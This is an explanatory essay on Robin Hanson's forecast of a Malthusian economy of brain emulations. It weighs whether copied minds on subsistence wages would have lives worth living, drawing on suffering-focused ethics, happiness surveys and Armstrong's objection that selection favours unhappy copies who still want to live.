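# Would an economy of copied minds be a world of suffering? Critiques of the Malthusian emulation scenario

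## Copied minds, subsistence wages and the priority of suffering

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as a computer program. If it worked, whoever held the program could copy it like any other file, and the copies could take jobs. The economist Robin Hanson calls an emulated person an "em". He argues that competition among ems would push their wages down to the cost of the hardware and electricity that keep them running. Economists call such a population Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a population grows until the typical worker earns only enough to stay alive.

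Writers disagree about what life in such an economy would be like. Hanson expects workers to be poor but to have lives worth living, meaning lives that contain more good than bad for them. Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom have described darker possibilities, including copies who want to live but are unhappy, and an economy that carries on with nobody conscious in it. Neither man holds that reducing suffering should come before everything else. Other writers do, or come close to it, and the quality of life in such an economy matters a great deal to them because a civilisation that settled space would multiply whatever kind of life its economy runs on.

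### From brain to program

Hanson described how to copy a mind in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* A neuroscientist scans one human brain in fine spatial and chemical detail. For each type of brain cell, researchers build a mathematical model of how incoming signals turn into outgoing signals and into changes inside the cell. They then connect the cell models to match the scan, producing a model of that one brain. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, Hanson argues, the brain model must respond to any input as the original did, so with artificial eyes, ears and hands it could hold a conversation or do the original's job. The person does not survive the scan with present methods. Technicians preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope.

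*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may capture her style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

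Nobody is close to doing this with a human being. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons in it. Work on insects is much further along. In 2026 a team published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. In March of that year the company Eon Systems showed a model fly brain steering a simulated body towards food and stopping on the way to groom. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), acknowledges that the neurons are simplified, that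 engineers chose by hand how brain signals should move the body, and that learning, hormones and inner states such as hunger are largely missing. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault argues in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly, since a connectome gives the number of connections between cells but not the strength of each one or the cells' electrical character. A short companion to the 2025 report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), identifies experimental data, not computing power, as the main obstacle. It says that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, but a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human simulation is "likely a few decades" away.

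### Why copying brings Malthus back

Malthus's argument depends on a population that can outgrow production. In the richer countries, production has grown faster than population for the past two centuries, but Bostrom has argued that this good fortune is temporary. Production has stayed ahead partly because each worker takes some twenty years to raise and must then learn a trade from the beginning. Ems need neither the twenty years nor the separate training. Hanson told io9 that once one em has been trained as a good lawyer, you can make a billion good lawyers.

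He then applies ordinary supply and demand. Once factories can make em hardware quickly, the wage for any job falls to the cost of renting and running hardware for one em, plus that em's share of the training cost, plus whatever bonus it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Mass copying makes the training share tiny, since a $10,000 course split across a million copies costs one cent each. The wage then mostly covers hardware, and pay that just covers hardware is an em's subsistence wage.

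Suppose, for illustration, that the first em can earn $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Suppose also that each new em makes labour a little less scarce, so that the hourly wage is $50 divided by the square root of the number of ems.

| Number of ems | Hourly wage | Left over after $1 running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $49.00 |
| 4 | $25.00 | $24.00 |
| 100 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| 400 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
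| 2,500 | $1.00 | nothing |
| 10,000 | $0.50 | a loss of $0.50 |

As long as anything is left over in the last column, either the em or a firm that owns it gains by making another copy. Copying stops being profitable when 50/√N = 1, where N is the number of ems, which gives N = 2,500. Eleven doublings turn one em into 2,048, so the fall from $50 to $1 takes slightly more than eleven. Hanson thinks an em economy could double every month. If the number of ems grew at that rate, the fall would take less than a year.

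Suppose the cost of computing then falls by half, to $0.50 an hour. Copying becomes profitable again and continues until there are 10,000 ems earning $0.50 an hour each. The total wage bill doubles, from $2,500 an hour to $5,000, but no em is richer, because an hour's pay still buys one hour of running time. A boom in demand also adds ems without making them richer. If the first em could earn $100 an hour instead of $50, with running costs back at $1, the population would again grow to 10,000 and the wage would again settle at $1.

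The square root is there only to keep the sums easy. With a cube root, the wage would reach $1 at 125,000 ems, after about seventeen doublings. Any rule under which the wage keeps falling towards zero as ems multiply eventually gives the same result. The argument does depend on nobody stopping the copying. A government could try to stop it, or could set a minimum wage, but Hanson expects such a place to lose ground to less scrupulous competitors, and its own employers to run hidden copies unless enforcement is draconian. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) applies the same arithmetic to a guaranteed income for everyone. Such an income can coexist with free reproduction for a long time when children arrive at the human rate, but with digital minds, they argue, it would require limits on reproduction almost at once.

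### Three measures of how a life goes

We can work out what an em can buy from its subsistence wage, but not how it feels. Human history is a poor guide here because people on subsistence wages have mostly been hungry, cold and ill, and an em in virtual reality need never be any of these. Hanson points out that even spectacular virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running the em's brain. So an em with nothing to spare could live in a virtual palace, though it could still be miserable there.

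Writers on ems have used at least three measures of whether such a life is good for the em living it. The first is hedonic tone, which is how good or bad an experience feels to the one having it. On this measure, a life goes well if its pleasant stretches outweigh its unpleasant ones. The second is how far the em gets what it wants, whether or not getting it feels like anything. The third is the em's own answer when asked whether its life is worth living or whether it is glad that somebody made it.

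In most human lives these measures roughly agree, so people seldom bother to separate them, but they can conflict. Suppose an em is a copy of a driven engineer. She wants her bridge to stand, and it will, but she is anxious and tired the whole time she works. Her preferences are satisfied, but her hedonic tone is awful. If someone asks, she may say that of course it was worth it. Another em feels good all day because her employer has adjusted her mood, but she never gets to write the music she still wants to write. A third enjoys his work and has everything he asked for, but believes on religious grounds that nobody should ever have copied him. Whether these lives are worth living depends on which measure is used, and knowing more about wages won't settle it.

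In an economy of copies, the subject's own verdict is the easiest of the three to rig, though it seems high-handed to tell someone who is glad to be alive that he is mistaken. Without anyone lying, an employer could ask a thousand people whether they would accept the life of a copy, copy only the most willing, and end up with a workforce that almost unanimously approves of its existence. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, and they conclude that informed consent is not a reliable protection. They want digital minds to be likely to approve of having been created, but they would still avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve.

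### Giving suffering priority

Two people can agree on how much happiness and suffering a world contains and still disagree about whether the happiness makes up for the suffering. Suffering-focused ethics is the family of views that prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness.

The strictest of these views is negative utilitarianism, which holds that only reducing suffering matters. The usual argument for it, which the philosopher Karl Popper gave in 1945, is that a person in pain makes a direct moral appeal for help, while a person who is doing well makes no similar appeal to be made happier. The asymmetry looks sharpest for new minds, because not creating a blissful em deprives no one, while creating an em in agony means that someone has to bear it.

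A more moderate position counts happiness, but gives it less weight than suffering. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing very large amounts of future suffering, defines a person's "normative exchange rate" as how much happiness it takes, by that person's values, to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Let H be the total happiness in a world, S the total suffering and r the exchange rate. The world is then better than nothing if H is greater than r × S. Someone who weighs the two equally has r = 1, and someone who would want ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering has r = 10. As r grows without limit, the position approaches negative utilitarianism. People usually arrive at a high rate by thinking about extremes. Many would want a very large number of hours of bliss in return for an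 hour of the worst torture, and for some no number is enough. The main weakness of this approach is that there is no agreed way to measure H and S before weighing them, and the Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that such comparisons involve subjective judgement.

In a 2017 essay, Lukas Gloor defends tranquilism, which sets no exchange rate between happiness and suffering because it gives a different account of what makes an experience bad. Gloor holds that an experience is bad when it contains craving, the felt need for one's present experience to change. A moment without craving is already as good as a moment can be, so someone at rest or absorbed in a task lacks nothing that ecstasy would supply. His main argument comes from introspection. He argues that pleasure seems to matter so much because we usually consider it while wanting it, and that when the wanting stops, so does the sense that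 something is missing. Of all these views, tranquilism has the most surprising consequence for ems. A worker calmly absorbed in spreadsheets on a subsistence wage would be having experiences that nobody could improve. A critic will answer that joy is better than mere calm even for someone who isn't craving it, and at that point both sides tend to have only their intuitions to appeal to.

The standard objection to the strict view is that it implies an empty world is best. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If only the reduction of suffering counts, the ruler ought to use it, because it would prevent all future human suffering. The same reasoning condemns any em economy that contains suffering. A trillion happy ems would be worse than none if even one of them felt a minor pain.

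In defence, Simon Knutsson has replied that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it would approve of killing everyone if enough happier beings could take their place. That is a fair point against a utilitarian critic, but it doesn't make the empty world more attractive. It seems better to give up the claim that reducing suffering is the whole of morality, and to keep a rule against killing, or respect for what other people want, alongside the aim of reducing suffering. Moderate exchange rates weaken the objection but don't remove it, since a high enough r combined with enough suffering leads to the same conclusion. Under tranquilism, the empty world is exactly as good as a world of perfect contentment.

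In practice, people who give priority to suffering do not recommend extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares preventing human extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures, some wonderful and some dreadful, a lottery that looks less attractive the more one cares about suffering. It concludes that people who share its priorities should work on preventing the worst futures. This may well be easier than achieving utopia, it argues, because utopia would take a great deal of control over how things turn out. It also advises them to compromise with people who want humanity to have a long future in space, partly because values differ and the other side may have a point, and partly because both sides do better by cooperating than by fighting.

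### Whether an em would feel anything

None of this matters for ems unless they have experiences, so the argument about their welfare takes as a working assumption that a faithful em is conscious. Bostrom and Shulman share this assumption, though they offer all their propositions "very tentatively". The assumption rests on the thesis of substrate independence, that a mind depends on the right pattern of computation and not on the material that carries it out, so silicon could support a mind as well as neurons do. A sufficiently accurate copy of a human brain would then have experiences for the same reason the original did.

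Bostrom and Shulman name two philosophers whose views they reject, John Searle and Ned Block. In 1980 Searle imagined something very like an em, in which a man who knows no Chinese operates a huge system of water pipes with a valve for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces correct Chinese answers, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He thought a program could copy the form of what a brain does without having the biological powers that produce a mind. In 1981 Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic stored list. Block argued that the machine behaves intelligently but has no intelligence, because its internal processes are of the wrong kind. This is a weaker objection to ems than it may appear, since an emulation in the strict sense has to share the brain's internal processes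 as well as its behaviour.

We cannot infer that an em feels from how it behaves. Hanson notes that an em could argue for its own consciousness as well as the original person could, but a sufficiently good imitation might do that too. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a neural network, based on the wiring of a nematode worm, that can control the body of a simulated fruit fly. A working body is therefore weak evidence that the right brain is controlling it. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that present models mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. Such chemicals play a large part in human mood, so an early em might have its original's skills but different moods, or no moods at all.

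On Searle's view, ems have no welfare. But if they are conscious, the size of the population matters a great deal. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, and that an em running at double speed has twice as much experience per hour. On their view, when cheaper hardware raises the population in the worked example from 2,500 ems to 10,000, it also quadruples the total amount of whatever they feel.

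## Hanson's em economy: poor workers with lives worth living

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) works out what might happen if engineers learned to copy a brain before they learned to write a program as clever as one. The essay appeared in *Extropy*, a small magazine for enthusiasts of future technology, and contains most of what Hanson has argued about ems since. It also explains that em workers might put up with their poverty because they would have been selected, out of everyone available, for being willing to live that way.

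### The lawyer who agrees to be copied

Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having more people like herself around, so she considers only whether the copy would find its life worth living. She decides it would if its wages and any starting money cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she will even agree to a copy that starts life in debt for its own hardware. She therefore keeps agreeing to copies until the pay for contract law falls to her minimum.

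Most lawyers might refuse these terms, but the few who accept can supply as many lawyers as the market will take. As long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up, pay falls to roughly the lowest wage any of them will accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of one woman make up a large fraction of the profession.

Hanson thinks wages could fall until nobody capable wants to make another copy at the going rate, or further, until any cut in an em's standard of living would make it work so much worse that it could not afford even the lower standard. He thinks people with today's values would stop making copies at the higher wage. But a copy inherits its original's values almost perfectly, so people who accept low wages soon make up most of the population. Lenders speed this up by seeking out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who are the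 most likely to repay.

Hanson does not expect ems to become as poor as possible. A lineage that copied itself just for pleasure would grow for a while, then lose ground to lineages that invested in becoming more productive. Ems would develop their skills and give up "frills" that don't pay for themselves, but they would keep some leisure, largely because it helps them work better.

The essay also describes ems who would suffer badly. Hanson expects that early brain models with faults, for example in the hormonal regulation of emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. A thief who stole one copy of an em could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. Investors might try to reshape an em's values with drugs or torture, restarting from the same saved state each time. Hanson does not advocate this and suspects it would be unnecessary, but he thinks someone would do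 it if it worked. His case for the em world rests on the typical em, and these ems are not typical. But someone who thinks it takes a lot of happiness to make up for a little suffering would still have to count them, since a small tortured minority could outweigh a great many decent lives.

### Speed, work and retirement

Hanson expanded the scenario into a book-length forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016). In 1994 he had pictured billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned, and in the book the workers are still copied from a tiny, carefully chosen group.

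Ems can also run faster than humans if someone pays for more hardware. The 1994 essay describes a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, with a brain running at about 260 times human speed, that would use about 16 watts and glow. In the book, a typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human, so it experiences about 83 years in a calendar month. An economy that doubles every month would therefore seem to grow rather slowly to the ems in it, even though humans would find the pace frantic.

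The book concedes that poor ems spend "a large fraction of their time working", but most have jobs that are at least modestly challenging, very good entertainment in their time off, and a "comfortable indefinite retirement" when they are no longer competitive. Even ems on near-subsistence pay could afford to retire indefinitely, because retirees can run more slowly than workers. Suppose running costs rise in proportion to speed, and one month of experience costs c. A working em at a thousand times human speed then costs 1,000c per calendar month, while a retired em at human speed costs c. If investments double every calendar month, a fund of c grows to 2c by the end of the month. The retired em can spend c, keep c, and repeat this for as long as the growth continues.

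The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib in June 2016, called very fast growth Hanson's "single craziest claim". He wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's current annual growth rate. If he is right, retirement becomes much harder to afford. At a return of 6 per cent a year, or half a per cent a month, the fund has to be 200c, or almost seventeen years of running costs.

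### The case for contentment

In an online discussion, Hanson was pressed to compare the em world with life now. He replied that ems would add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of human lives that would exist anyway, and said, "That sounds good to me." His reasons are scattered across the book, blog posts and comment threads, but they fit together as an argument:

1. Near-subsistence incomes were normal for almost every animal that ever lived, and for almost all humans until a few centuries ago.
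2. Those lives were mostly worth living. Poor people report being happy, a point Hanson made in the title of a blog post, *Poor Folks Do Smile*.
3. Ems would escape the worst parts of poverty, such as hunger, sickness and squalor.
4. Em lives would therefore be worth living too, and trillions of them would be a great good.

The last step contains a moral claim as well as a factual one. Someone could agree that every em is content and still deny that creating contented ems benefits anyone.

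### What historical poverty can tell us

The historical claim holds up well. The economic historian Greg Clark told PBS that the world fit Malthus's account until about 1800. Hanson says that about a billion people still live near subsistence. Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would be comforted to hear that their child faced the same fate as almost every animal in history.

Caplan is right that a common fate can still be a bad one. But Hanson also argues from history that anyone who thinks em poverty makes life not worth living seems to imply that the typical human ancestor should never have existed. Some people who give priority to preventing suffering would accept that. Others can wish their ancestors' lives had gone better without taking a position on whether those lives should have happened. Ems differ from our ancestors in that we may still have a decision to make about them.

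The em economy also limits population in a very different way from pre-modern societies. Before modern medicine, hunger and disease accounted for much of the limit, and roughly half of all children died before growing up. In the em economy, growth stops because the next copy would not earn enough, so nobody chooses to make it. Wages can settle without anyone starving. This helps Hanson's case, since an em could have a peasant's income without a peasant's high risk of early death.

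### Asking the poor

Very poor people give mixed answers when surveys ask how their lives are going. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) uses such surveys to argue against the romantic view that people with very little enjoy life just as much as richer people. In the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, people rated their lives from 0 for the worst possible life to 10 for the best. Finland averaged 7.7, Malawi 3.3, Sierra Leone 3.0 and Afghanistan, the lowest, 1.4. These countries differ in more than income, but poorer countries show a strong tendency to score lower.

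It weakens when we look at smaller groups. In 2001 the psychologists Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener published interviews with 83 slum residents, sex workers and homeless people in Calcutta. Their overall satisfaction with life was slightly below neutral, but on average they were satisfied with particular parts of it. Eric Galbraith, Chris Barrington-Leigh and their colleagues found a more striking result in a study that McGill University publicised in February 2024. They surveyed 2,966 people in small communities living close to nature, at 19 sites around the world. Most had very little money, but average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and at four sites it was above 8, as high as in Scandinavia.

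So people can have little money and be very satisfied, though the average person in a very poor country isn't. The small communities may do well because they have food, land and relatives, which income figures don't include. An em wouldn't go hungry, but it's less clear that it would have the equivalent of land or relatives.

People adapt to a great deal, and poor people do smile. In surveys from the late 2000s, Afghans were about as happy as Latin Americans and 20 per cent more likely than Cubans to smile in a day. But smiling is evidence about mood, while the ladder measures how people judge their lives overall, and neither shows the threshold above which life is worth living. Hanson's argument depends on em lives being above that threshold. The surveys were not designed to find it, and a woman who rates her life at 3 may be very glad to be alive.

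These figures also all describe ordinary people, which ems would not be. Caplan thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He is criticizing Hanson's habit of predicting ems from human averages, but his point may help Hanson on welfare, since people who love to work might be happy in conditions that would make the rest of us miserable. Hanson's case would then depend on who gets copied, and evidence that poor people in the past smiled does little to support it.

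### Ng's animals, and why ems differ from them

Hanson's appeal to animals conflicts with an argument that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published in 1995. Ng supposed that enjoyment evolved to reward success and suffering to punish failure. Both use up bodily resources, and each further unit takes more than the last. In most species, far more young are born than can survive to breed, so failures greatly outnumber successes. Ng concluded that nature probably contains more suffering than enjoyment.

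In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng published a correction of an error in Ng's 1995 model. The corrected model no longer showed whether suffering or enjoyment was greater.

A simplified version shows why either total enjoyment or total suffering could be greater. Suppose one animal in five succeeds and feels enjoyment E, while the other four fail and each feel suffering S. The gap between the two outcomes, E + S, motivates the animals, and evolution favours producing a gap of a given size with the fewest resources. Four animals use resources on suffering for every one that uses them on enjoyment, so the most efficient design has mild suffering and intense enjoyment. Whether the one winner's enjoyment outweighs the four losers' suffering depends on how steeply resource use rises with intensity.

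| Cost rises with | Winner's enjoyment compared with one loser's suffering | Total enjoyment compared with total suffering |
|---|---|---|
| intensity to the power 1.5 | 16 times | 4 times |
| the square of intensity | 4 times | equal |
| the cube of intensity | 2 times | half |

Nobody knows which row, if any, describes real animals. In an illustration with parameters they thought plausible, Groff and Ng found that creatures with more intense experiences may lean towards suffering. Given this uncertainty, neither Hanson nor his critics can rely on animals to show whether poor lives are worth living.

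The model applies poorly to ems. It depends on a large majority failing, but an em exists only because someone expected it to earn enough to cover its costs. A sensible lender wouldn't fund five lawyers expecting four to fail. The em economy also hasn't tuned its workers' feelings to save resources. A scan copies human pleasures and pains unchanged, and Hanson assumes that brains stay too hard to understand for anyone to redesign them much in this era. Selection then chooses between whole people, without changing the resources that a feeling such as hunger uses.

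Ems that take long-shot gambles look more like Ng's animals. Hanson describes gambles that would pay enormously if they succeeded, but that will probably leave the copy without money or hardware. He expects selection to favour ems who regard losing such a gamble as little worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk. If he is wrong, there could be many frightened losers for each winner.

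### What would still hurt

The claim about hunger and sickness is the strongest part of Hanson's case. He made it in a discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book about artificial intelligence. Another participant replied that these benefits are limited, because once nothing hurts and the view is beautiful, improving either further can add only so much pleasure.

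An em's remaining troubles would be mostly psychological, and Hanson's own writings suggest several. For example, he thinks the desire for children may be the hardest human value to change, but children would be rare in the em economy because they would be a poor investment. That could leave a vast number of ems wanting children and almost never able to have them.

Low status might also make poor ems unhappy. Hanson argues that it hurts less when nearly everyone is poor, but poor ems could still compare themselves with plenty of richer people. In Caplan's earlier summary of the forecast on Econlib, biological humans live far above subsistence because they own land, capital and machines, while the machines live on their wages. The 1994 essay also allows for ems who seem like "gods" beside the others. And an em scanned from a prosperous lawyer would remember having been one.

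Hanson has also suggested that fear might be useful. In a 2010 post reprinted in *Our Past*, a collection of his blog writing, he contrasts the easygoing habits of foragers with the stoicism and self-control of farmers, and expects the farmers' style to suit ems better. Religious ems might more easily accept deletion when a better version arrived, and low incomes might help a society enforce its norms through fear. In a companion post he writes that self-control made farmers "more stressed and suicidal", so em culture would borrow from the more stressed of the two ways of life. Farmers' lives may still have been worth living, but this picture is much less pleasant than that of the cheerful worker in a virtual palace. Caplan also worries that owners could threaten ems with pain, but this depends on whether anyone owns them.

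### One per cent or fifty per cent

Peter McCluskey, reviewing the book on his blog Bayesian Investor, noted that "near subsistence" covers very different lives. Ems would have some ability to limit wage competition, though less than they wanted, and he wondered whether they would earn 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. He thought Hanson was hinting at 50 per cent. In a reply under the review, someone who appears to be Hanson guesses that 10 per cent above subsistence is typical, with variation between ems.

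Suppose subsistence already covers the sleep and rest an em needs to work well, a full working day is twelve hours, and an em can work less for proportionally less pay. It can spend its surplus on time off or save it until it can afford to retire at human speed. The table uses the two growth rates from the retirement example and counts years and months as the working em experiences them.

| Pay above subsistence | Extra time off each day | Or: saving needed to retire if investments double monthly | Or: saving needed at 6 per cent a year |
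|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 7 minutes | 100 months | about 1,670 years |
| 10 per cent | 65 minutes | 10 months | about 170 years |
| 50 per cent | 4 hours | 2 months | about 33 years |

An em with a 50 per cent margin has its evenings free, while one with a 1 per cent margin has time only for a short break, and a 2 per cent rise in the price of electricity would push its costs above its income. A margin also lets an em turn down a horrible job or survive a bad month, so it probably affects how much the em worries as well as what it can buy. The 1994 essay suggests that a family of copies could protect the margin by deciding centrally how many members to make, much as a software company limits supply to keep its price up.

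Pay that is 10 per cent above subsistence does not make a life 10 per cent better than neutral, and an em that loves its work could have a wonderful life on subsistence pay alone. The moral value of its life depends on the balance of good and bad experience, and a small surplus of good can disappear if suffering is given more weight. Suppose an em's average day contains 11 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If the two count equally, the day comes out at +1, and a trillion such days are a trillion times as good. If suffering counts double, the day comes out at 11 − 20 = −9, and a trillion such days are a catastrophe. Even people who weigh happiness and suffering equally often balk at adding up small surpluses in this way. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the idea that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent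 ones.

### Forecast and approval

Hanson says his main aim is to predict what would happen with little regulation, which he considers the standard baseline for judging any particular rule. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, likewise introduced his book as an attempt to inform choices about the future by predicting what is likely to happen. Others have read the book as advocacy. The podcaster Socrates (2016), in a post also titled *The Age of Em*, called it an "efficiency utopia" whose inhabitants live to work.

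Someone can accept Hanson's forecast that wages would fall to subsistence without approving of the result, and a reader who finds the em world appalling can use his economics to look for ways to prevent it. Hanson does approve, on the whole, but less firmly than his critics sometimes suggest. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he asks readers to learn what ems enjoy and take pride in before disowning them as descendants. If readers still want to disown the ems, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

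In *Staying Like Foragers*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson thinks it likely that our civilisation will fall and that others much less like foragers will replace it, perhaps built by descendants of today's Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews. If so, ems might come later, and the people available for scanning might be closer to his stoical farmers. This would have less effect on whether a given em's life would be worth living.

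Hanson argued in 1994 for speeding up the technology, because a delayed transition would be more sudden and more unequal. If voters insisted on doing something, he preferred taxing ems to banning them, with the proceeds going to people who lost out. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. But the tax might not leave the ems any poorer. In the worked example where the hourly wage is $50 divided by the square root of the number of ems, a tax of $1 an hour doubles the cost of running each em to $2. Copying then stops at 625 ems instead of 2,500, and each still has $1 an hour after tax. In Hanson's view, the tax would prevent 1,875 lives worth living. Someone who thinks the suffering in those lives outweighs the happiness would want a higher tax.

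## Armstrong's objection: copies that want to live but are unhappy

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, set out his objection in "Malthusian copying: mass death of unhappy life-loving uploads", a post on the online forum LessWrong. He does not dispute that Hanson's forecast is useful, but he argues that competition favours ems who agree to copying and want to go on living, whether or not they are happy. If a miserable em agrees to every copy and a contented one usually declines, the miserable em will have more descendants.

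Hanson came close to Armstrong's point himself in 1994, when he wrote that most ems would soon come to "value life even when life is hard or short". Someone may value a hard life because they enjoy it, or they may hate most of it and still be desperate not to lose it. An employer gets a worker either way, but Hanson's claim that em lives would be good depends on the workers enjoying them.

### How one willing em takes over

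Suppose there are 100 ems. Ninety-nine are content and refuse to make copies at the going wage, perhaps because they think a copy deserves better. The hundredth is miserable and agrees to make them. If its line doubles every week, then after n weeks the line has 2ⁿ members and makes up 2ⁿ/(99 + 2ⁿ) of the population.

| Week | Content ems | Miserable ems | Miserable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
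| 4 | 99 | 16 | 14% |
| 7 | 99 | 128 | 56% |
| 10 | 99 | 1,024 | 91% |
| 14 | 99 | 16,384 | 99% |

Nobody's life gets worse in these fourteen weeks. The 99 refusers end up outnumbered, but they live as they did before and may even do very well. In a passage quoted in *RacingTowardTheSpike excerpt*, Hanson says that someone who limits their copying might turn a nest egg into a fortune and leave a few very rich descendants.

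The world as a whole can still get much worse. If each content life counts as +5 and each miserable one as −5, the total turns negative in the seventh week. Parfit's repugnant conclusion is milder because the extra lives in it are at least slightly good, so someone who accepts trillions of lives barely worth living could still be appalled by Armstrong's world.

The example assumes that the miserable em works as well as the others, that its copies stay miserable in whatever jobs they get, and that demand keeps up with the doubling. A passage on Econlib about em wages states two further assumptions: enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and they have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

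The most important assumption is that every content em refuses to be copied. If just one accepts, its line grows as fast as the miserable one, and after ten weeks 48 per cent of ems are miserable instead of 91. Employers can then choose between the two lines, and if misery makes workers even slightly worse at their jobs, the content line should outcompete the miserable one. Employers wouldn't need to hire miserable ems for their talent either, since easy copying makes the most skilled ems as plentiful as any other kind.

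The strength of the objection depends a lot on how rare it is for people to be willing to make copies on low pay. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, one participant argued that if a large fraction of people would do so, finding them takes very little selection. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidates for scanning are content and 100 are miserable, and that 10 per cent of the content candidates accept the terms but only 2 per cent of the miserable ones do. Selecting for willingness then leaves 90 content people and 2 miserable ones, which raises the content share from 90 per cent to about 98.

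This comfortable result may not last. If the two miserable lines gain 5 per cent a week on the others, they draw level after 78 weeks. They might gain because a contented person can decide that there are enough of her already. *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, an online essay, describes wanting as large a proportion as possible of one's future selves to be happy, without being concerned with having more of them. People who feel that way would leave few copies.

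Another participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion gave a nastier reason why people might agree to be copied even if their copies would be unhappy. Some people don't identify with their copies at all, and an egoist of this kind might agree without any assurances about what would happen to the copy. Unlike Hanson's contract lawyer, he wouldn't ask himself whether his copy would find its life worth living. His copy would inherit the same indifference, so it would agree to be copied too.

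### Hanson's charge and Armstrong's answer

In the comments, Hanson used his argument about our ancestors against Armstrong. He said Armstrong seemed to think that most past lives were not worth living, but apparently valued his own life, so he must see people like himself as a rare exception. Hanson concluded that, above all, Armstrong wanted to stop change enough for people very much like himself to stay dominant in the future.

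Armstrong answered that he would prefer those past lives to have been better, "rather than there were more of them". He also denied wanting to stop change, and said he wanted more excitement, freedom and fun. To avoid the Malthusian outcome, he would eagerly embrace a world without mathematicians, men, academics or white people, and without himself or any copy of him. He rejected worlds with little individual choice and a great deal of death, "with possibly a lot of pain". As "possibly" implies, Armstrong does not put suffering before everything else, and he would object to the em world even if it involved less pain than he feared.

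This shows that he isn't being selfish, but not whether he would choose many modest lives or fewer lives overall if those were the only options.

Hanson's remark that trillions of extra ems with lives worth living "sounds good to me" came from the same discussion. It assumes that the ems' lives would be worth living, which Armstrong doubts. Hanson also said that people overestimate their influence over such matters. He thinks we can't choose whether the future has ems, though we might bring an em world about slightly sooner or make the transition more stable. Armstrong agreed that the forecasts could help people who wanted a different outcome, but felt that Hanson sometimes presented them in ways that made the default outcome look more attractive.

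### Wanting without liking

Research on the brain shows that it is possible for a creature to keep asking for more of a life it dislikes, as Armstrong's unhappy ems do. Such a creature seems to be making a mistake because people usually pursue what they enjoy.

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, one of the scientists who did this research recalls that the team had assumed until the late 1980s that wanting and liking necessarily went together. Experiments on rats, which Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, changed their minds. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do, so researchers can gauge liking from their faces. The researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of some rats' reward systems. These rats stopped eating, drinking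 or going after any reward, but they still reacted as though they liked sugar solution when someone put it in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without liking it more.

Something similar happens in people. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a tiny dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless, yet they kept choosing the one with cocaine.

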